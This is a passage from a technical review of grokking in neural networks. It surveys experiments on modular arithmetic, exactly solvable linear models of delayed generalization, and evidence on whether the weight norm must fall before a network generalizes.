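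In experiments on modular addition, a transformer's accuracy on unseen pairs was already above chance during the plateau. It matched the share of test pairs whose reversed form was in the training set, which suggests that the network had gone beyond memorizing the training pairs and learned that a + b equals b + a. On division, where order matters, accuracy before grokking was close to zero.

### Features that improve after the fit

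In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) give better evidence for progress after memorization. They trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. Before starting the final 20 runs, they chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. Throughout this period, every network got all its training pairs right, and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to over 90%.

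The features were measured in two ways. The first was the share of the variation in the hidden activations that depends only on the sum a + b, which rose from about 2% to 12%. The second was the accuracy of a new output layer, fitted to the hidden activations on the training pairs alone and never put into the network. It reached 90% on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did. For much of the plateau, the hidden layer already contained enough information to generalize, but the network's own output layer did not yet use it.

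This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding that their network had a working general circuit before test loss fell. However, this experiment used an unusual training method in which each update has a fixed length regardless of the gradient's size, so the weights keep moving even when the loss is nearly flat. The networks also had weight decay. The experiment shows that features can improve while the training loss stays level, but not how common this is under Adam or plain gradient descent. In a one-layer transformer trained with a similar method, training loss even rose while accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100%.

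### Computing the destination in advance

Progress is easier to measure if we know which solution the network is heading toward. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) work this out before training for tasks based on groups, which are sets of elements with a rule for combining them. Their main example is the 120 permutations of five objects. A network trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs of permutations and must predict the product of each remaining pair. All 20 networks had memorized their training data by step 390, but the median grokking step was 64,050, with a range of 27,600 to 160,500.

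The network represents each permutation by a list of numbers, its embedding. Reading one of these numbers across all 120 permutations gives a point in a space with 120 dimensions. Jeong and colleagues split this space into blocks, which play the same role for permutations as frequencies do for modular addition. Each block comes from a standard way of writing the group's elements as matrices. If the matrices of block i have d_i rows, the projection onto that block is a table with one row and one column for each element. The entry in row x and column y is

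$$P_i(x,y) = \frac{d_i}{|G|}\;\overline{\chi_i\big(x\,y^{-1}\big)}$$

Here |G| is the number of elements, y⁻¹ is the inverse of y, χ_i is the sum of the diagonal entries of an element's matrix, and the bar denotes the complex conjugate. All of this can be computed from the multiplication table without training. For addition modulo n, a block and its conjugate together contain the cosine and sine of one frequency k, and the projection's entry for x and y is (2/n)cos(2πk(x − y)/n).

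To solve the task, the chosen blocks must distinguish all the elements, and the embedding must contain each chosen block in full. For permutations of five objects, one block records only whether a permutation is even or odd, so it fails to distinguish the 60 even permutations from one another. The two smallest blocks that work each have 16 dimensions, and Jeong and colleagues call either one a right subspace. They also prove that any subspace that respects the symmetry of the multiplication table must consist of whole blocks.

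Keeping the embeddings inside the right subspace throughout training cut the median grokking step from 64,050 to 150. Projecting the embeddings only once, at the start, gave 240 to 270 steps. Networks kept in the right subspace also grokked without weight decay. Random subspaces of the same size did not help, so having fewer dimensions to search can't explain the effect.

A partial head start helped too. Let α₀ be the share of the embedding's squared norm that starts in the right subspace. With random starting weights it is about 16/120, or 0.133. The grokking step τ followed

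$$\tau \approx t_0 + C\,\alpha_0^{-p}$$

with p around 3.2, so doubling the starting share cut the second term about ninefold. Jeong and colleagues fitted this curve only to runs with a head start, and it predicted a median of 63,158 steps for ordinary runs, within 2% of the actual figure. The exponent is less certain, since it was 4.4 in a second set of runs.

### A search without much randomness

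Jeong and colleagues' results fit amplification much better than blind search, although they call the delay a search. If a quantity grows faster the larger it is, a larger starting value shortens the wait by a power law. In the disjoint-PolyNet with k = 3, relevant weights that start at w₀ become infinite at time 1/w₀. More generally, growth at a rate proportional to α^(1+p) takes a time proportional to α₀^(−p) to reach a distant threshold. Jeong and colleagues give a similar argument for their formula, but they have not shown that the alignment in real runs grows this way.

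Increasing the power of the gradient noise a hundredfold changed the delay by a factor of only 1.10, and networks still grokked when the gradient was exact. Across these runs and others with different weight decay, the delay ranged from 45,700 to 137,600 steps, mostly because of the weight decay. The wide spread of the original 20 runs doesn't support blind search either. If grokking had been equally likely at every step, with the same median, about five of the runs should have grokked before step 27,600, but none did.

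To test whether alignment affects the delay or only correlates with it, they interrupted ordinary runs at step 5,000 and rotated the embeddings toward the right subspace. This shortened the delay in all five runs, by a median factor of 2.2. The same rotation at step 30,000 shortened it by a factor of only 1.4, as we would expect if the network had already made some of this progress on its own.

But alignment does not account for all of that progress. Rotating the embeddings away from the right subspace had almost no effect, because the networks recovered within 1,400 steps. When ordinary networks grokked, their median alignment was only 0.545, and some generalized fully without their alignment ever rising much above that.

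Progress was also uneven during the delay. At step 10,000, 96% of the part of the logits that reflected the group's structure was in the block that records only whether an element is even or odd. That block by itself can't bring accuracy above 1 in 60. The block that eventually solved the task began to grow noticeably only around the middle of the delay. It overtook the even-or-odd block shortly before test accuracy completed its jump, and the memorizing part of the logits disappeared between those two events.

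## Models simple enough to solve exactly

A trained transformer has too many interacting weights for anyone to calculate how long its plateau will last. Researchers can calculate this for some much simpler models, several of which are linear. Most of these models have fixed features, yet they fit their training data long before they generalize. It is less clear whether their delays have the same cause as the delay in modular arithmetic.

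### A linear student and its teacher

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained a linear "student" to copy a fixed linear "teacher". Each has d weights, one per input, and the inputs are independent random numbers with variance 1. The dimension ratio γ is d divided by the number of training examples N. (The paper swaps two symbols, writing λ for this ratio and γ for weight decay.)

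Let D be the student's weights minus the teacher's. The student's error on an input x is D · x, so the average squared errors are

$$\text{training loss} = D^\top \Sigma D, \qquad \text{test loss} = D^\top D, \qquad \Sigma = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N x_i x_i^\top$$

Both losses measure the length of the same vector. The test loss weights all directions equally because new inputs vary equally in every direction, while the training loss weights each direction by how much the training inputs happen to vary along it, as given by the matrix Σ.

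Without weight decay, and with small steps, gradient descent gives a linear equation with an exact solution:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -2\eta\,\Sigma D \quad\Rightarrow\quad D(t) = e^{-2\eta\Sigma t}D(0)$$

Here t counts steps. Along a direction where the training inputs have variance ν, the error shrinks as e^(−2ηνt). If the test loss starts at 1 and the initial error is spread evenly over all directions, then

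$$\text{training loss} \approx \big\langle \nu\,e^{-4\eta\nu t}\big\rangle, \qquad \text{test loss} \approx \big\langle e^{-4\eta\nu t}\big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over directions. Directions with a small ν cause the delay. Errors there add almost nothing to the training loss, so gradient descent corrects them slowly, but they count fully in the test loss. The two losses also obey an exact relation: the test loss falls at 4η times the current training loss. Once the training loss is tiny, the test loss can only creep down.

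For large random samples with γ below 1, a standard result called the Marchenko–Pastur law says that the variances range from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)². Late in training, the smallest variances dominate both losses, which then shrink at about the same rate and keep a fixed ratio:

$$\frac{\text{test loss}}{\text{training loss}} \approx \frac{1}{(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2}$$

The delay is the time the test loss takes to make up this factor and reach the level that the training loss reached earlier. Since both shrink at a rate of 4η(1 − √γ)², the delay is

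$$\Delta t \approx \frac{1}{2\eta\,(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\sqrt\gamma}$$

With η = 0.01, the formula gives the following values.

| γ | Smallest variance | Late ratio of test to training loss | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 12 | 716 |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | 380 | 56,000 |

The delay becomes infinite as γ approaches 1, because the smallest variance goes to zero and training stops correcting errors in that direction. Above 1, there are more input dimensions than examples, and the training data do not vary along a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the directions, so training never corrects errors there. With γ = 1.5, the training loss goes to zero while the test loss stays at a third of its starting value.

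When γ is below 1, weight decay of strength λ prevents the student from matching the teacher exactly, which it could otherwise do. If λ is small, both losses level off at values proportional to λ², with the test loss higher than the training loss by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 at γ = 0.9. When γ is above 1, weight decay helps by removing the student's random starting weights in the directions without data, which takes a time proportional to 1/(ηλ). The data still give no information about the teacher's weights in those directions. Since the teacher's weights are on average the same size as the student's starting weights, weight decay removes only half of the error there, and at γ = 1.5 the test loss falls from a third of its starting value to about a sixth.

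The weight norm explains little when there is no weight decay and γ is below 1. The student's weights start about as large as the teacher's and end up equal to them, so the norm does not fall overall.

### Is the jump an artifact of accuracy?

The student's output is a number, so Levi and colleagues had to choose which answers to count as correct. They followed the student-teacher experiment in *Omnigrok* and required the squared error to be below a tolerance δ. The errors follow a bell curve whose variance is the loss, so accuracy depends only on the loss:

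$$\text{accuracy} = \mathrm{erf}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2\,\text{loss}}}\right)$$

Accuracy reaches 95% when the loss falls to δ/4, but nothing special happens to the student at that point. Levi and colleagues therefore conclude that grokking in this setting is an artifact of how accuracy is defined and doesn't mark a change from memorization to understanding.

With γ = 0.9, η = 0.01 and their tolerance of 0.001, training accuracy in their solution reaches 95% near step 2,400. By then the test loss has fallen from 1 to about 0.02, but test accuracy is only 17% and takes about another 20,000 steps to reach 95%. The formula for the delay gives 56,000 steps because it is exact only for extremely small tolerances. With a tolerance of 0.1, the same run would show a delay of about 2,000 steps.

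The argument works for tasks like this one, and Kumar and colleagues also found that the choice of threshold can make a student-teacher run appear to grok. But the argument does not carry over to modular arithmetic, where the test loss itself stays high and then falls, whereas in the linear model it falls from the first step. In the original division run, growing confidence in wrong answers can explain why the test loss first rose, but not why it later fell to near zero, which requires right answers. Confidence also can't explain why the squared test error stayed flat for eight rounds in the kernel method of Mallinar and colleagues.

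Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. The addition networks that Nanda and colleagues studied formed their circuit during the plateau, and researchers can find the circuit without choosing an accuracy threshold.

### Noise that can almost separate the classes

A linear model's test loss can also rise before it falls. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, showed this for logistic regression, which classifies by the sign of a weighted sum and trains with cross-entropy. In their task, one input reveals the class almost perfectly and d others are noise. The model should put nearly all its weight on the informative input, but it can also fit the training set using accidental patterns in the noise.

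Let b be the weight on the informative input and S the vector of weights on the noise. If the informative input has size 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the accuracy on new data is

$$\text{test accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{b}{\sigma\lVert S\rVert}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. Perfect generalization therefore requires b to become much larger than ‖S‖.

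Whether this happens depends on whether a model could classify every training example correctly using the noise alone. In large samples, this is almost always possible when γ = d/N is above ½ and almost never possible when it is below. Above ½, the loss keeps falling as b and S grow together, so their ratio settles and the model never generalizes perfectly. Below ½, S stops growing because making it too large would misclassify some examples, but b continues to grow in proportion to log t, and accuracy approaches 100%.

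Just below ½, the noise can almost do the job. S then grows very large before it stops, and b needs a long time to overtake it. Beck and colleagues solved a version with only two data points that shows how strong this effect is. When the noise is large, the time for the test loss to reach a low threshold, divided by the time for the training loss, grows in proportion to

$$\exp\left(\tfrac12\big[\ln(1-2\gamma)\big]^2\right)$$

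Raising γ from 0.45 to 0.495 makes this ratio almost 3,000 times as large. Physicists call this critical slowing down. Near the point where one solution replaces another as the stable one, very little pushes the system from the old solution to the new one.

The delay occurs without weight decay, and the weights grow throughout. Under gradient descent, test accuracy rises from the start, unlike in the original experiments. With Adam and γ = 0.495, it stayed at chance (50%) before rising, because Adam quickly made S large. Beck and colleagues regard this difference as superficial. The model depends on an informative input with very little noise. When they added more noise, accuracy levelled off below 100% and the test loss eventually increased without limit.

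Besides nearness to a threshold, the model's constant term can also cause delay in such classifiers. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, studied two classes separated by a fixed gap. The best boundary passes through the origin, so the constant term should have no effect. But late in training, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the gradient. If one class has more of these examples, they push the constant away from zero and shift the boundary.

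The shift equals the constant divided by the norm of the weights. The constant stays bounded while the norm grows in proportion to log t, so the boundary returns to the origin very slowly. In this model, generalization improves because the weight norm rises. Once the constant has settled, halving the shift requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

### A weak feature among uninformative ones

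None of these linear models has the feedback that makes a feature grow faster as it gets stronger. Gning and Dohmatob add this feedback by making one weight a product. Their data resemble those of Beck and colleagues. The label y is 1 or −1, one input equals sy, and the other d inputs, z, are pure noise with variance 1. The signal strength s (ε in the paper) is small, but the informative input still determines the label exactly. In this model, γ is d/n, where n is the number of examples, so it excludes the informative input.

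The model's output is

$$f = uv\,(sy) + w\cdot z = c\,y + w\cdot z, \qquad c = s\,uv$$

so c measures how much the model uses the informative input. A perfect model has c = 1 and w = 0. With squared error, weight decay λ and equal starting values for u and v, gradient descent with small steps gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = (1-c)\,a - (B+\lambda I)\,w$$

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = 2s\,(1-c-a\cdot w)\,c - 2\lambda c$$

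Here a, the average of yz over the training set, measures accidental correlations between noise and labels, B is the covariance of the noise in the training set, and I is the identity matrix. The second equation contains the small factors s and λ, so c changes slowly while w adjusts quickly.

During the fast stage, the noise weights w fit as much as they can of whatever c leaves unexplained. With d noise inputs and n examples, they can account for a share of about γ by accident. The remaining error is therefore about (1 − γ)(1 − c), and putting this into the slow equation gives

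$$\frac{dc}{dt} \approx 2s(1-\gamma)\,c\,(1-\beta-c), \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda}{s(1-\gamma)}$$

This is logistic growth, the S-shaped curve that Nam and colleagues derived for a product of two weights. Here c levels off at 1 − β. As c rises, the noise weights shrink in proportion to 1 − c because they have less left to fit.

The model thus groks with λ = 0. The delay comes from a weak signal, a small starting value c₀ and the small share of error that the noise leaves over. The time to reach a level c* is

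$$T \approx \frac{1}{2s(1-\gamma)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\ln\frac{(1-c_0-\beta)\,c^*}{c_0\,(1-\beta-c^*)}$$

If there are more noise inputs than examples, the model can use the noise to fit the labels exactly. No error then remains to strengthen the informative feature, so test accuracy stays at chance.

### How weight decay can prevent success

Weight decay keeps c from reaching 1, so whether the model succeeds depends on how large c must be. In this model, test accuracy is

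$$\text{test accuracy} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{c}{(1-c)\sqrt{\gamma/(1-\gamma)}}\right)$$

Gning and Dohmatob ran experiments with n = 400 and d = 360, so γ = 0.9. At that ratio, 95% accuracy requires c to reach about 0.83, which is possible only if β is below 0.17. With s = 0.01, λ must therefore be below about 0.00017.

The results matched this threshold. With s = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, β equals 1, and the model never reached 95%. With s = 0.1, the threshold is ten times higher, and the model reached the target at every λ tested. Successful runs reached it at about the predicted time.

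The equations also reproduce the pattern of accuracy seen in grokking. If c starts at 0.1, training accuracy is above 99.9% after the fast stage, while test accuracy is about 51%. With s = 0.01 and no weight decay, the formula predicts that test accuracy will reach 95% at about 1,900 units of time, or 3,800 steps at the learning rate of 0.5 that Gning and Dohmatob used for gradient descent. Adding weight decay of λ = 0.0001 lengthens the delay by about a third.

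Weight decay has this effect because the general solution needs larger weights than the memorizing one. To reach c = 1 with s = 0.01, u and v must each grow to 10, giving a squared norm of 200. Fitting the labels with noise alone needs a squared norm of only about 9. This reverses the premise of the weight-norm explanation, so weight decay works against generalization. Real networks may differ from the model in this respect, and in modular addition Varma and colleagues found that general circuits usually need less norm once there is enough data. But the example shows that the effect of weight decay on the delay depends on which solution needs less norm.

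With d = 395, the noise can fit almost everything, so c must reach about 0.94 for the same accuracy, and the growth rate is one-eighth of that with d = 360. Without weight decay, the model still reached 95% accuracy at about the predicted time. When the signal was very weak, weight decay of λ = 0.00001 was enough to keep the model from reaching 95%. Near γ = 1, the theory predicts that leftover noise adds a further wait, which exceeds the time to learn the feature by a factor that grows in proportion to ln(1/(1 − γ)).

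### Delays that need a penalty

Two other papers study simple models that do grok because of regularization. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) study ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights. They prove that it fits its training data early, generalizes badly for a long time afterward, and eventually generalizes well. They define all three stages by the loss, so the objection about accuracy thresholds doesn't apply.

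The model has more features than training examples, so the data determine only part of the weight vector. Gradient descent fits that part quickly, but only weight decay acts on the rest, so the time to generalize is proportional to 1/(ηλ), as in the linear model that Kim solved. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues with 100 examples, 1,000 features, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the bounds imply that the model fits the training data before roughly step 1,500 and generalizes after step 12,000.

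The proof is general, but the experiments use a weak test of generalization. The teacher's weights have norm 1 and each feature has variance 1/1,000, so the average squared target is 0.001. Xu and colleagues count a test loss below 0.01 as success, which a model that always outputs zero would achieve. The student can therefore pass without learning anything about the teacher, and training mostly has to remove the effect of its starting weights. In their experiment with fully trained two-layer networks, the target is the zero function.

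In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found late generalization in linear regression and in Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts from similarities between examples, and training adjusts a few settings, such as how close two inputs must be to count as similar. Miller and colleagues suggest that grokking can occur whenever training penalizes both error and complexity. If complex solutions with low error are easy to reach from the start and simple ones are not, the model first finds a complex one, and the complexity penalty then moves it slowly toward a simple one. This extends the weight-norm explanation to other measures of complexity.

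The experiments support this mechanism in the settings tested. In linear regression and Gaussian process classification, removing the complexity penalty eliminated grokking. A Gaussian process fitted to a sine wave from three starting points grokked only from the one with low error and high complexity. But the linear example is contrived. It has two training points and three useless inputs, and its starting weights are 0.9 on each useless input and 0.0005 on the useful one. In Gaussian process classification, training also changes the standard against which complexity is measured, so the values at different times are not strictly comparable.

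Their most useful result for neural networks is that uninformative inputs lengthen the delay. They trained networks on six arithmetic tasks modulo 7, with between 10 and 40 random bits added to each example, and the delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of added bits. The solvable models also predict longer delays with more noise inputs, though through different formulas. However, the networks were trained with weight decay.

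### How close these models come to grokking

These models reproduce the order of events and the strong dependence on the amount of data. In the models of Levi et al., Beck et al., and Gning et al., the delay becomes extremely long near a critical ratio of inputs to examples, and with fewer examples than that, the model never generalizes fully. This resembles the experiments of Power et al., where removing a few percent of the table could multiply the delay. Beck et al. conjecture that grokking in general occurs near such critical points. They have not derived such a point for modular arithmetic, and similar curves don't show that the mechanism is the same.

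Late generalization does not require weight decay, a falling norm, an adaptive optimizer, rounding errors or new features, since at least one of these models has a delay without any of them. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a delay can arise in any system where training corrects one part of the error faster than another, and many systems do this.

These models mostly do not have to construct features. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the useful input is present from the beginning and is enough to determine the label, so training only has to give it more weight. They give sparse parity as an example of the harder problem, where a network must first discover which inputs to combine. Levi and colleagues found that their equations also describe a two-layer network with 200 nonlinear hidden units, but they expect this only when the network is wide enough to behave almost linearly, as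 in the lazy regime. Kim's theory also treats the relevant directions as fixed, but his test on modular addition showed that feature learning changes them enough to affect the numerical results.

Modular arithmetic has no separate set of noise inputs either. A network memorizes a sum from the same two symbols that it needs for the general rule, and it must turn those symbols into waves before it can easily express the rule. These formulas therefore have no obvious value of γ for arithmetic modulo 97, and they can't predict whether the delay before generalization will be 1,000 steps or 100,000.

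## Must the weight norm fall before a network generalizes?

The weight norm does not have to fall before a network generalizes, because some networks have grokked while their weight norm rose. These runs refute the strict claim that the norm must be lower after generalization than when the network first fitted its training data. They are weaker evidence against the idea behind that claim, that a general solution needs smaller weights than a memorizing one to produce equally large outputs.

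### Runs in which the norm rises

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained a network with one hidden layer on 49% of the table for addition modulo 97, using squared error and plain gradient descent without regularization. The network grokked, and the norms of its weight matrices began to grow just as test accuracy started to rise.

Gromov also wrote down weights that solve the task, which helps explain the growth. Each hidden unit adds two waves, one for each input number, and squares the result:

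$$\big(\cos(\omega_k a+\varphi_k)+\cos(\omega_k b+\varphi'_k)\big)^2 = \cos\big(\omega_k(a+b)+\varphi_k+\varphi'_k\big) + \text{other terms}$$

Here ω_k = 2πk/97, and the phases φ are random. The output layer combines the waves as in clock arithmetic. Training produced approximately the same weights.

If these waves have an amplitude of 1, the output for the right answer is 1/388, while the target is 1. The output is proportional to the cube of the weights, so the weights must be about 7.3 times as large to reach the target. The starting weights have a typical size of 1, so the norm has to grow for the loss to approach zero. But a memorizing network also has to bring its outputs close to 1, so the growth doesn't show which solution needs a smaller norm.

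The norm also rose in Kumar and colleagues' run on addition modulo 23, and in the StableMax runs of Prieto and colleagues. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) follows a small feed-forward network for longer. Without weight decay, the network's norm rose continuously, and it grokked but later stopped generalizing. With a weight decay of 0.01, the norm fell or levelled off, and test accuracy stayed high. Controlling the norm may therefore matter more for keeping a general solution than for finding one.

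### Rewarding large weights

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, made the norm rise on purpose. The starting point was the handwritten-digit experiment from *Omnigrok*, with 1,000 training images, large starting weights and AdamW. Golechha then changed the loss L to reward large weights:

$$L' = L - \delta\sum_i w_i^2, \qquad \delta = 2\times10^{-10}$$

The network grokked even though its weight norm kept rising. The small reward for a larger norm can outweigh weight decay because Adam magnifies small gradients. Once the ordinary gradient has nearly vanished, the reward contributes a gradient of −4 × 10⁻¹⁰ w. With ε_Adam at its usual 10⁻⁸, this gives an outward step of about 0.04ηw, while the weight decay of 0.01 gives an inward step of 0.01ηw.

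Truong and colleagues cite this result as grokking without weight decay, but weight decay was on throughout. The experiment is therefore evidence that the norm need not fall, but it does not show that regularization is unnecessary. It is unclear which loss Golechha used, because the text describes cross-entropy but the list of settings gives mean squared error. In a second experiment, on film reviews, the norm fell as usual.

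Golechha concludes that the weight norm does not cause grokking. That conclusion is too strong, because a factor can cause grokking in some networks without being necessary in all of them.

### Other penalties

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with other penalties. They trained a small network with Adam on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97. It grokked with an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. It also grokked with a nuclear norm penalty, which is proportional to the sum of a matrix's singular values and favors matrices that use few independent directions. With the ℓ1 penalty, the network generalized even though its ordinary weight norm increased. Nanda and colleagues never got grokking from an ℓ1 penalty in their transformer, so its effect must depend on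 the network or the settings.

A linear problem gives a cleaner counterexample. The model has to recover 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 random weighted sums. Many sets of numbers fit all 30 sums. Starting near zero, gradient descent first approaches the set with the smallest Euclidean norm, so moving to any other exact fit must raise the norm.

To see why in a smaller case, suppose the only training example is 2a₁ + a₂ = 2 and the true answer is (1, 0). The alternative (0.8, 0.4) fits equally well and has a smaller Euclidean norm, 0.89 instead of 1. But its absolute values sum to 1.2, compared with 1 for the true answer. A small ℓ1 penalty therefore moves the model from (0.8, 0.4) to the true answer, and the Euclidean norm rises.

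Ordinary weight decay cannot solve the larger problem, because the fit with the smallest norm misses about 70% of the squared length of the true vector on average. When Notsawo and colleagues started from large weights and used weight decay, the test error dropped abruptly as the norm fell, but the model never found the true numbers. So a falling norm is not sufficient for generalization either.

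They also found that depth can replace the penalty. If each number is a product of several weights that start small, gradient descent recovers the true numbers without regularization. But the delay before generalization was extremely short with two weights per number and absent with more, so these runs are evidence that models can generalize without a penalty, but not evidence of grokking.

### Learning from a network that has already grokked

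Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report that the weight norm rose throughout training with Adam and no weight decay. However, their one-layer transformers learned addition or subtraction modulo 107 partly from the output probabilities of a teacher that had already grokked the same operation modulo 113.

Without a teacher, however, a network trained on 30% of the table with StableMax and Adam did not grok within 15,000 steps, while one with a weight decay of 1 did. The rising norm in the taught networks shows that a general solution can have a larger norm than the starting weights, but not that a network can find such a solution from the labels alone.

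### Where grokking occurs without weight decay

Without weight decay, results depend on the loss, network depth, the amount of data and sometimes numerical precision. All runs in this table learned from labels alone.

| Loss | Network | Task and share of table used | Result without weight decay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | One hidden layer | Addition mod 97, 49% | Grokked, norm rose | Gromov |
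| Squared error | One hidden layer | Addition mod 23, 90% | Grokked after a short delay, norm rose | Kumar and colleagues |
| Squared error | More than one hidden layer | Same settings as shallow networks that grok | Did not generalize | Prieto and colleagues |
| Cross-entropy | Two-layer transformer | Division mod 97, 50% | Grokked, last-layer norm rose | Thilak and colleagues |
| Cross-entropy | One-layer transformer | Addition mod 113, 30% | Did not grok | Nanda and colleagues |
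| Cross-entropy, float32 | Two hidden layers | Addition mod 113, up to 70% | Improved until softmax collapse | Prieto and colleagues |
| Cross-entropy, float64 | Two hidden layers | Addition mod 113, up to 70% | Improved further before collapse | Prieto and colleagues |
| Cross-entropy, float32 or float64 | Two hidden layers | Addition mod 113, 40% | Stayed at chance | Prieto and colleagues |
| StableMax | Two hidden layers | Addition mod 113, 40% | Grokked, norm rose | Prieto and colleagues |
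| StableMax | One-layer transformer | Addition and subtraction mod 107, 30% | Did not grok in 15,000 steps | Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi |

Most of the failures involve small training sets or deeper networks. But the experiments differ in several ways at once, so the table can't separate these causes. The main exception is the set of runs with two hidden layers in which Prieto and colleagues changed the precision or the loss but kept the network the same.

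The failures are also weaker evidence than the successes, because a network that has not grokked might still do so later. Gromov says that with plain gradient descent on around 20% of the table, grokking might take an extremely long time. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), which studies networks that classify states of a simulated magnet, reports no grokking with standard starting weights and no weight decay. But its grokking runs used different starting weights as well as weight decay, so either could explain the difference.

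### How the weight-norm view can respond

When weight decay is on, the norm usually falls before a network generalizes. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), all six configurations grokked near the bottom of the norm's decline. In the five networks of equal width, the typical size of a weight at that point was 0.022, with a standard deviation of 0.003. This consistency fits the idea of a norm threshold, but weight decay might bring these networks to similar norms whether or not they generalize.

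Whether the norm matters can also depend on the loss. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that with cross-entropy on handwritten digits, generalization came entirely from a falling norm. The starting weights in that experiment were 100 times their usual size, so a fall was likely to help. The paper also concludes from its experiments with squared error that a change in norm is not always necessary.

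One reply to the counterexamples is that the raw norm is the wrong quantity when a network can rescale its outputs. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* asks whether a network whose weights are all 10 is really more complex than one whose weights are all 1. In a homogeneous network with κ layers, a fairer measure is the norm needed for a logit margin of fixed size:

$$\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert}{m^{1/\kappa}}$$

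where θ stands for the weights and m for the logit margin. If the norm of a three-layer network doubles while its margins grow 16-fold, this ratio falls by about 21%. A rising norm under cross-entropy or StableMax is therefore compatible with the efficiency argument of Varma and colleagues, whose measurements on modular addition mostly support it. Something similar applies to Gromov's run, where the training loss was still falling and the outputs were still approaching their targets.

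This reply does not cover every case. In the linear problem of Notsawo and colleagues, the model already fits its training data almost exactly before it generalizes, so growing outputs can't explain the rising norm. In Gning and Dohmatob's model with λ = 0, the generalizing solution also requires larger weights than the memorizing one.

Some other measure of complexity may fall instead. This is well supported when training penalizes that measure, as in the linear problem with the ℓ1 penalty. The choice of weights also affects which measure matters. If each number a in that problem is a product uv, then

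$$u^2+v^2 \ge 2\,|uv| = 2\,|a|$$

with equality when u and v have the same size. An ordinary penalty on the squared weights u and v then acts like an ℓ1 penalty on a. This helps explain why Notsawo and colleagues got true grokking from large starting weights and weight decay when they used products, but not when they trained the numbers directly.

However, the claim becomes untestable if researchers can choose the measure after seeing the results, since some measure will almost always fall. Golechha proposes an entropy of the weights, −Σ|w| log|w|, which fell during generalization whether the norm rose or fell. But this measure can fall simply because the weights change size. A weight of 0.2 contributes 0.32 to the sum, but only 0.23 if it shrinks to 0.1 and zero if it grows to 1. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also objects that several such measures detect grokking without a theory of why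 generalization is delayed.

Experiments that intervene on a measure are more useful. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) separates the norm from spectral entropy, which is low when a few directions dominate, and finds that entropy is more closely tied to the delay in generalization. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, describes work by Han and colleagues on relative flatness, which measures how little small changes to the weights affect the loss, after correcting for rescaling. Han and colleagues found that preventing flat solutions delayed generalization, sometimes where there had been no delay before.

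Gradient descent may also be biased toward efficient solutions, even without regularization. Lyu and colleagues' theory supports this for classification, where training can keep enlarging the margin relative to the norm. But accepting this explanation means giving up the claim that the raw norm must fall, because without weight decay, cross-entropy can approach zero only if the logits grow without limit. In the linear problem, gradient descent's preference for small norms leads to the memorized solution, so the bias doesn't always help. Adam may have a different bias, which *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) imitates with a tiny penalty on the largest absolute weight.

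Finally, supporters can say, largely correctly, that they never claimed a falling norm was necessary in every setting. Nanda and colleagues wrote only that their own networks needed weight decay or some other regularization. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Paper summary: Omnigrok, grokking beyond algorithmic data*, an *Omnigrok* co-author agreed that fixing the norm sounds too simple to work for all tasks. But a limited claim is testable only if its supporters say in advance which settings it covers.

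### An experiment for deep networks with cross-entropy

The question remains open for deep networks trained with cross-entropy on small training sets. A good test would use Barron and colleagues' corrected cross-entropy and no weight decay to train the network with two hidden layers that Prieto and colleagues trained on 40% of the addition table.

The network would also have to keep learning. With ε_Adam at 10⁻³⁰, Adam's steps would stay near full size until the logit margin reached about 69. The calculations would need float64, because float32 cannot store the squares of such small gradients. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the norm would keep the effective learning rate from falling.

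If the network grokked while its norm rose, a falling norm would not be necessary even in this case. Measuring the norm needed to reach a fixed margin would then test the efficiency argument. If that norm also failed to fall, the general solution would not be more efficient than the memorizing one.

If the network did not grok, a second set of runs could add weight decay but rescale each layer after every step to keep its norm from falling below its value when the network first fitted the data. Grokking in these runs would mean that weight decay helps other than by lowering the norm. Truong and colleagues' fixed-norm experiments come close to this test, but they fix only the total norm, so a network can still reduce its logits by shifting weight between layers.

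## What sets the length of the delay?

Networks can grok while their weight norm rises, but the norm could still determine how long they take, at least when training uses weight decay. Truong and colleagues trained a small feed-forward network on addition modulo 59. With weight decay λ = 1, the norm rose during memorization and then fell, and the network generalized when the norm reached about 55. This critical norm varied by only 1 to 2% when the training set ranged from 30 to 65% of the addition table. With λ = 3, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the time to grok sevenfold but changed the critical norm by less than 1%.

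### Why the correlation is not enough

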